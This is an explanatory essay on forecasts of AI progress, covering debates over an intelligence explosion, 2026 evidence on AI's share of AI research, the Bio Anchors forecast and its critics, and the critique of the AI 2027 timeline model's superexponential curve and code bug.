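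The length of a research cycle matters too. A large training run can take three months or more, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result before building on it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability cannot grow to infinity by a finite date unless the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero. Even if cycle times don't shrink this way, growth could still be faster than exponential, which might be dangerous enough. So Ord's result counts against the 41 months in the table, but much less against the general worry about an intelligence explosion.

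Some omissions work in the other direction, making runaway progress seem less likely than it is. Most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways for an AI to use tools. The formula also counts a more capable AI as more ordinary researchers, but one outstanding scientist may find what any number of mediocre ones would miss. Another omission is that better AI earns more money, which buys more chips.

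Rationalists disagree about these limits as well. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that self-improvement "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical", and that he doesn't think anyone knows which. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because Kokotajlo's seem to need a multi-step argument, which he can't entirely follow, for why a shortage of computing power won't slow research. In *AI Futures Model: Dec 2025 Update*, the AI Futures Project lowered its *AI 2027* estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation.

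### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion assumes far too much growth. It requires AI progress to keep accelerating until AI is far more intelligent than humans. He finds that the best-known philosophical defenders of this claim, including Bostrom, have not given the strong evidence it needs.

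Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks would also slow an explosion, since a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Better hardware may also add little to performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to improve at a steady rate.

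The chip figures are weaker evidence for Thorstad than they look. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the work grows fast enough. An 18-fold rise in research is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times, or about once every two years. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, so the *r* for computer chips was around 5. Progress would therefore have exploded if better chips had supplied all the research effort, even though each discovery was getting harder.

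Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of research includes spending on equipment as well as people, and that AI would not automatically produce more laboratories. An *r* that counts only labour, which is what AI would add, would be lower. So we can't tell whether an explosion is possible just from ideas getting harder to find.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They suggest possible ways around each obstacle, such as continuing to improve one model instead of training each new one from scratch.

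Their more persuasive reply is that a dangerous explosion need not last long. They calculate that the pace of progress rises tenfold after about nine doublings of software quality. Even if growth then stopped accelerating, as Thorstad expects, AI would have gained several years' progress in a year and a half. Whether that is enough to reach superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is, which *r* doesn't measure.

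### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would be sceptical even if AI research did speed up. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will probably change the world over decades, as electricity did. After someone invents a method, someone else has to turn it into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals.

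Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives anyone much power. A great deal of knowledge comes only from trying things. A clever designer can choose a better drug to test, but it still takes months to see whether patients recover. Some events are hard for anyone to predict, and they do not expect AI to forecast elections much better than trained people do. If they are right, even very capable AI would gain influence slowly, and people would have many chances to notice and correct mistakes. That would weaken the last premise of the argument for extinction.

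Alexander agrees that adoption is hard. His median estimate is that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs ten years after AGI arrives. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs they were useful for, and AI has spread faster so far. A business that bought computers had to hire people to install them, whereas AI could set itself up and train the staff. He thinks regulation is the best reason to expect a longer delay, though it has delayed even Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

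However, his median estimate for the time from AGI to an AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is only four years. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI therefore arrives before ordinary offices finish adopting human-level AI. He also grants that inventors usually need many people to tinker with one generation of technology before they can build the next, which could limit even a superintelligence. But he points out that technology now advances far faster than it did in 4000 BC, so the speed of tinkering can't be constant.

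Slow adoption would probably delay AI research less than any other work. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, and the companies that build the AI already employ the people it would assist. Even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt an AI product, the company that makes it can use it to build a better one.

Even so, faster AI research might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* abilities that help improve algorithms from the *broad* abilities that matter to the economy. An AI can test a change to code in minutes and learn from the result. It can't learn biology or management that way, because feedback from the world is slower and less clear. Narrow abilities could therefore run away while broad ones improved at about their present speed. Forecasts of an explosion and of slow social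 change could then both come true, at least for a while. That period might still be dangerous, since hacking is also largely digital. Narayanan and Kapoor later looked for common ground with several *AI 2027* authors in a joint statement.

### Evidence from 2026

AI already does much of the work in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

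Anthropic has nonetheless found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. Automating a large share of tasks can produce only a modest gain. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, a project whose tasks had to be done one after another would finish in 74% of the usual time, which is a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Half of the work would have to disappear before the speed doubled. This calculation ignores the help that Claude gives with the remaining work.

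METR's November estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which may seem to point the other way, covers only well-defined tasks and is uncertain enough to allow for much less than a doubling. Faster progress alone would not show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues count an acceleration as self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in human labour or computing power for training, and Anthropic has been adding both. Claude's help may also produce only a one-off gain.

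Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI would have to help with research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They estimate that raising an AI's score by one point takes roughly a 15% improvement in the efficiency of algorithms. They also assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort (an *r* of 1), because both have recently been tripling about once a year. On that assumption, each 15% improvement takes 15% more effort than the last, so each extra point of capability must make research at least 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing.

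The best available figures suggest that it has added less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at the start and the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

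They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. People often overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. METR's own survey of technical workers in 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below Anthropic's figure. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may have added more than the early ones.

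The threshold also depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 1.4, each point would need to add only 11%, and if it were 1.9, the threshold would be about 8%, below what the engineers reported. The comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues count chips as part of research effort, while the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 count only people. Still, the result is less reassuring if the higher estimates of *r* are right.

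OpenAI's figures are equally ambiguous. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI would hardly use so much computing power this way if it gained nothing from it. But if research effort has suddenly grown this much, the accompanying progress is less impressive, and the true return to research may be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

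Chan and colleagues also draw on the work of Cunningham and his co-authors, but emphasise that AI's contribution, though still below the threshold, is probably approaching it. The group of more than 20 includes Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so concern about an explosion can no longer be dismissed as a peculiarity of the Rationalists. Pachocki and Clark have access to evidence that outsiders don't, though they work for companies that hope to automate research and raise money partly on that prospect.

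The possible size of the workforce is the main reason for their concern. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 of them to do a researcher's daily work. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert will cost no more to run than today's AI, and it doesn't address whether 20 million researchers could find enough useful experiments to do. But even if most of them hindered each other, research would change greatly.

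Forecasters are divided too. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave a median chance of 8% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Experts gave 20%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because an AI could build its successor without making progress three times faster.

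Much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, and almost no evidence of how much a given gain in capability adds to research output. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

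## How was the date of AGI estimated before AI 2027, and what went wrong?

The landmark AGI forecast of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She tried to work out when somebody would be able to afford enough computing power to train a human-level AI, but she left out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Her forecast is called Bio Anchors because she anchored her estimate of the necessary computation to quantities from biology. She shared a draft on LessWrong in September 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

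She was forecasting *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander's first article on the report, *Biological Anchors*, suggests that such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as people, so Rationalists have mostly treated her date as a date for AGI.

### From brains to a date

Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain does. She then asked how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does the same amount. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, took about 10^23 FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

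Nobody knew which biological comparison was the right one, so she used several.

| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | FLOPs needed with 2020 methods | Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 3 years |
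| Genome | a network with about as much information as human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, tasks of months or years | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | what all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 2 years |

The horizon matters because an AI that must finish a year-long task before learning whether it did well needs far more training than one that finds out in seconds. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

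She then projected how much companies would spend on training, how much computation a dollar would buy and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the first year *t* in which

S(t) × F(t) ≥ C / A(t)

where S is spending in dollars, F is the number of FLOPs a dollar buys, C is the requirement with 2020 methods and A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. If C is 10^31 and algorithms become 100 times as efficient, for example, a company has to be able to afford 10^29 FLOPs.

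*Biological Anchors* put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded her original result to about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She raised the probability by 2036 to 35% and moved the median to about 2040, attributing the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events.

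### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in December 2021. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue with a series of forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with them. Yudkowsky also includes his own failed 1999 forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 2020.

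Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year a computer could first draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky considers it equally useless to predict the date by comparing the computation of brains and computers. He thinks this comparison seems more reasonable only because we know so little about how brains, or the first AGIs, use computation.

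Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress against the past. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two or three years, they became roughly 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the methods of 2006 should then be able to match any AI of 2021 with 50 times its computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train deep networks at all. His objection was a good one, and the rate of algorithmic progress later proved to be the most inaccurate of Cotra's parameters.

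In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that even if researchers find a better route to AGI, the expensive one will eventually become affordable, so the biological figures give at least a rough latest date. It also asks how Yudkowsky can know that 2050 is too late an estimate if the figures carry no information. He conceded that these objections had some merit and now made two separate claims: that the method tells us very little about the date, and that he had other reasons to expect AGI sooner.

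The idea of a latest date has problems too. Lin points out in *Biological Anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of AI designs that is small enough to search but still includes one capable of AGI. Without such a set, even all the computation in evolutionary history might not be enough to find one. Yudkowsky similarly suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. AI has since gone much further, although today's models also rely on training methods that GPT-3 lacked.

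In this dispute, the best-known Rationalist attacked quantitative forecasting, whereas outside critics such as the economist Tyler Cowen want people who worry about AI to produce more formal models.

### How far off was the estimate of algorithmic progress?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, February 2026) revisits the forecast. Alexander finds that progress has come largely from computing power, as Cotra assumed, and that she was fairly close on companies' spending and the price of computation. She didn't account for training runs getting longer. Her big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates 200%, meaning their efficiency triples each year.

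The error compounds. Over five years the two rates give

1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 and 3^5 = 243

so by 2025 companies were getting about 65 times as much from the same computation as Cotra's rate implied. At 30% a year, a 243-fold improvement would have taken until 2041. Cotra had also set a limit on how far algorithms could improve by 2100. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors it was about 100-fold, which Epoch's rate exceeds in less than five years.

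Cotra took her figure mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the amount halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers can't work directly on a target that nobody has reached, and adjusted the rate down. But even the unadjusted rate gives only a 13-fold gain in five years, so the adjustment accounts for a factor of less than four in her error, and the paper for a factor of about 18. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements.

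A simplified version of the model shows how the growth rate affects the date. Alexander puts the required increase in effective computation (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. If effective computation grows by a factor *g* each year, this increase takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years. *Takeoff Speeds Update* gives two values for *g*: about 2.5 in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had added AI's help with research to Cotra's approach, and about 12 in Epoch's data. Starting from 2020, the lower rate gives a date of 2050 and the higher one 2031. Cotra's actual calculation was more complicated, but the simple one comes very close to her median when it uses the lower rate.

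These figures suggest that a single bad parameter doesn't fully explain the error. The gap between 2.5 and 12 is a factor of 4.8 a year. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 (3 / 1.3), which leaves about 2.1 for computing power. Alexander blames algorithms more heavily, saying that the forecasters expected 3.6-fold growth and got 10.7-fold. However, he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computing power alone, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Algorithmic progress is still the largest single error on either account.

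Alexander reports that John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. *Takeoff Speeds Update* reaches about the same year for AI that could do all the work people did in 2020. But the new growth rates alone move its date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift depends on an estimate, based on thin evidence, that AI in late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

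Even the tripling is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better training data. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more at larger scale, such as the transformer, so efficiency could improve more slowly if spending on chips fell.

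No one can check the forecast itself yet, because transformative AI has not arrived, and 2050 could still prove a good guess. The evidence so far contradicts some of Cotra's inputs, but the judgement that her date was twenty years too late is based on newer forecasts.

### Uncertainty in the wrong place

Because Cotra published her reasoning and a model that readers could adjust, others could find its weaknesses. She acknowledged that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the forecast depended on Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, but he also noticed that the estimate for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had estimated.

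Her stated uncertainty was still too small to cover the error. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn had called the model overconfident because it used single values for things like algorithmic progress instead of a range of possible rates.

The forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on how much computation AGI needs. In the simplified model, a requirement ten times too high delays the date by two and a half years, while getting the growth rate wrong delays it by nearly twenty. Alexander finds that throwing out every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result. The growth rate's importance is easy to miss because the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, which makes the forecast look extremely cautious. Most of that caution concerned the amount of computation needed.

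David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a separate problem with the starting point in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet even at the slow rate Cotra assumed, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years, far more than the tenfold margin she allowed.

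A weak forecast is not a reason to relax. The flaws found so far in Bio Anchors mostly made its date for AGI too late. Alexander complains that many people saw the flaws and concluded that they could go on expecting nothing unusual.

### Could the model have given any date?

Some critics think correcting the parameters doesn't address the main problem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* accepts rough estimates when whoever makes them understands each part. If someone multiplies five numbers and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (2^√5). But if one of the numbers is meaningless, so is the result, and averaging it with other calculations of the same kind doesn't help.

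The evolution anchor, the essay's main example, gets more than 90% of its computation from nematodes, or tiny worms. Alexander thinks this did no harm, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. *Contra* compares this to an economist's growth forecast that runs from the Second Coming at the bottom to the arrival of helpful aliens at the top. The middle of the range might look sensible, but you would wonder how the economist arrived at it.

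The two also disagree about whether AI has changed as Yudkowsky expected. Alexander sees no new method important enough to upset Cotra's projections. *Contra* points to *test-time compute*, which lets a model work on a problem for longer before it answers. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the one before. Some recent progress therefore came from something Cotra's model did not measure. One commenter on the essay calls this a gain of about two years that cannot go on for long, because extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

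With this many adjustable inputs, a model's output can also follow opinion. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, the interval that the writer Charles Platt had said AI forecasters always predict, and blamed "tunable underdetermined parameters". Kokotajlo recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, though he agrees that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. When Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she also moved in the same direction as opinion around her, without much new evidence to prompt it.

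That suggests, but doesn't show, that she chose her inputs to reach a respectable date. She knew of only one other systematic study of algorithmic progress, and it pointed to a similar or slightly slower rate. Even the unchanged figure from her main source would have made the forecast too late. Still, she had to make several other choices with little evidence, and Kokotajlo's 2030 depended on judgement just as much as her 2050 did. He later dropped the biological anchors and used his own estimate of the computation AGI would need.

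## Does the timeline model behind AI 2027 hold up?

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* uses METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain, and it includes the feedback loop that Cotra left out. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique showing that one of the model's two main curves reaches infinity within four years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The authors corrected several errors, replaced the model in December 2025 and have since added measures that rely less on this kind of curve. The new model is sounder, but its dates still depend largely on its authors' judgement.

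### The milestone and the forecasts

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. By this definition, the company could also use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers. The agents would write the code for experiments but would not have to decide which experiments to run.

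Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives each median, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

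The overall judgement allows for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics. Both methods gave 2027 as one of the most likely single years, and the story used that year.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method estimates how long AI's time horizon must become and when it will reach that length. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 working months, while Lifland's estimate was 10 working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real projects, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are neater than real work and its human testers were not the best experts.

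METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every 3.5 months from 2024, though few models had come out in that shorter period. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. He gave another 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

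The AI 2027 timeline model then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI internally than the public can use. It repeated the calculation many times, each time drawing values from their ranges.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, an attempt to list what separates success on a test from success in a job. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, and estimates when AI will score about as well as the best human could in eight hours. It then estimates how much longer it will be before AI can handle month-long coding projects with clear instructions and automatic tests. AI then has to cross six more gaps, one at a time. The table shows the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

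| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last six rows add up to roughly 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch, though medians of such lopsided ranges don't add exactly. FutureSearch used the same dates as Lifland for RE-Bench and expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than he did. Yet its median was four years later than his, mainly because it expected the gaps with the least data to take longer.

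Lifland's estimate for working without tests shows how rough these figures are. He guessed how much AI would lose without automatic feedback, multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real projects give even less feedback, and took 10–50% of the result because earlier progress would already have helped. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

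In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters caution that a team of AI agents has to decide which approach to try, divide the work and combine the results, and that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. *Comments on AI 2027* raises a more general objection, that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they knew about. A reply in the same piece accepts the warning but argues that earlier tests were more obviously far from the real goal. Lifland had allowed 5.5 months for anything he had missed, with a range of 1 to 30 months.

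### Faster research

Both methods measure the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 rate. In the model, progress accelerates as AI helps with the research. Lifland expected algorithms to be improving 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI by the time a superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. The model attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, and assumes that AI speeds up only the algorithms. With Lifland's figure, overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast.

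Lifland and Jurkovic adjust every run of the simulation for AI's help with research, so even the runs they called exponential grow faster than exponentially. The superexponential runs accelerate both because of this adjustment and because faster-than-exponential growth was already built into them.

### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main target was the 10% rule. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. Together, *n* doublings take

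4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The term 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings it includes. After *t* months the horizon is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where −6.58 is log 2 / log 0.9. At 45 months the formula divides by zero and the horizon becomes infinite. When titotal asked it for the horizon in 2030, it returned a complex number.

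The starting value makes no difference to when the horizon becomes infinite, and the target makes surprisingly little difference to the forecast. Without any research speed-up, the two forecasters' targets give these results:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
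| 10 working years (Lifland) | about 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |

Lifland's target is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The longer target makes the forecast date 28 months later if the doubling time is constant, and eight months later under the 10% rule.

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested the model by starting it from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This adds about 36 doublings, but the formula above still reaches Jurkovic's target after 45 months, compared with 29 before. On this curve, an AI that could do almost nothing in 2025 would become a superhuman coder in under four years. In the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs use the other curves, on which 36 extra doublings take well over a decade. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the 10% curve than against the whole model.

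Lifland replied that nobody who thought AI had such a tiny horizon should give the superexponential curve a 45% chance. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model fails at that starting point, but said it was only meant to run forward from 2025. That limit is reasonable, but because the formula's results depend so little on how far AI has to go, Lifland and Jurkovic needed good evidence for choosing it.

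### Why expect each doubling to be easier?

Their best argument was that long tasks may resemble each other more than short ones do. A month-long project takes planning that a day's work doesn't, but a two-month project may need few skills that a one-month project doesn't. Under the 10% rule, going from a week to a year is about half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53.

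titotal was sceptical. An amateur can often get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project calls for experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who can keep a project going reliably for a year has solved most of the problems of keeping it going for ten. An AI doesn't age or change its priorities, so he expects further doublings to become easier for it. He may well be right, but nothing in his argument makes the reduction 10% rather than 2%.

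Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the recent acceleration in METR's data. But METR had suggested that training AI to act as an agent might have given a one-off boost. That training might equally have produced a faster but steady rate of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic also noted that companies, which once kept finished models for months, now release them sooner. But this means the older models existed earlier than METR's release dates suggest, so the true trend is slower than the graph shows. They now mark this argument as mistaken.

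METR's later results can't settle the question. Without any research speed-up, constant doubling gives an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours in July 2026, and the 10% rule gives 4.5 hours. These differ by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the possible error in METR's horizons. The gap becomes large only later, with constant doubling giving about 22 hours by August 2027 and the 10% rule about 225 hours.

### Does the model fit the past?

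titotal added the research speed-up to the authors' best-guess values and compared the results with METR's record. The so-called exponential curve matched it loosely, and the superexponential one matched it badly. He then fitted two curves of his own, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 models METR had measured. One followed the authors' formula, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other accelerated more gently. They fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

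Mowshowitz answered that the superexponential curves describe something that has hardly begun, so they shouldn't be expected to match old data. This is a good reason not to reject them for fitting badly, but it also means the old data can't support them.

The forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. titotal calculates that continuing METR's long-term trend would reach Jurkovic's target in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Jurkovic's best-guess superexponential curve, with research speed-ups, would reach his own target in mid-2026 and Lifland's by the end of that year. The best models of July 2026 had 50% horizons of perhaps 12 to 24 hours, far short of the 240 hours at 80% reliability that Jurkovic's target requires. His best-guess curve was therefore too fast, though the full forecast always included much slower ones.

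titotal also ran the speed-up calculation backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a bug that explains much of the discrepancy. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Halfway there, the code gave

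√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

They had meant to apply the calculation only to the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

When the model is run backwards in time, the faulty version's speed multiplier falls below 1, which would mean that researchers in 2022 were slower than researchers with no AI. The intended version's multiplier levels off at 1. This would make present algorithmic progress about 10% faster than in the past, in agreement with Jurkovic's estimate. Correcting the bug moved the model's median forecast about nine months later.

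### The unused curve and the misleading graph

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used this result. It used date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed these ranges and agreed that the write-up should have distinguished clearly between the two. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had omitted the ranges, which were in one of its tables.

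The S-curve was also weaker evidence than it looked. When titotal let a computer choose the upper limit, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. AI 2027 had assumed a limit of about 2.0, well above the 1.5 it took as the best human level. Lifland replied that a limit of 0.5 makes no sense when known solutions score 1.0, and his argument is stronger on this point. But if forecasters have to choose the limit themselves, the curve gives much less independent support for the date.

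From the RE-Bench date onwards, the method repeats the time-horizon calculation with a shorter target and new guesses for the starting values. It assumes that horizons will by then double every three months, even in runs where the doubling time is supposed to be constant. Mowshowitz was more troubled by the targets. Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the horizon needed in the first method differed by a factor of 80, but they chose identical ranges for the second.

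The most embarrassing error was in a graph that *AI 2027* used to explain its forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and omitted METR's two oldest models. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the last, but the timeline model used 10%. With that model's starting values, the horizon would become infinite after 30 months at 15%, compared with 45 months at 10%. The curve also did not come from the timeline model. Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

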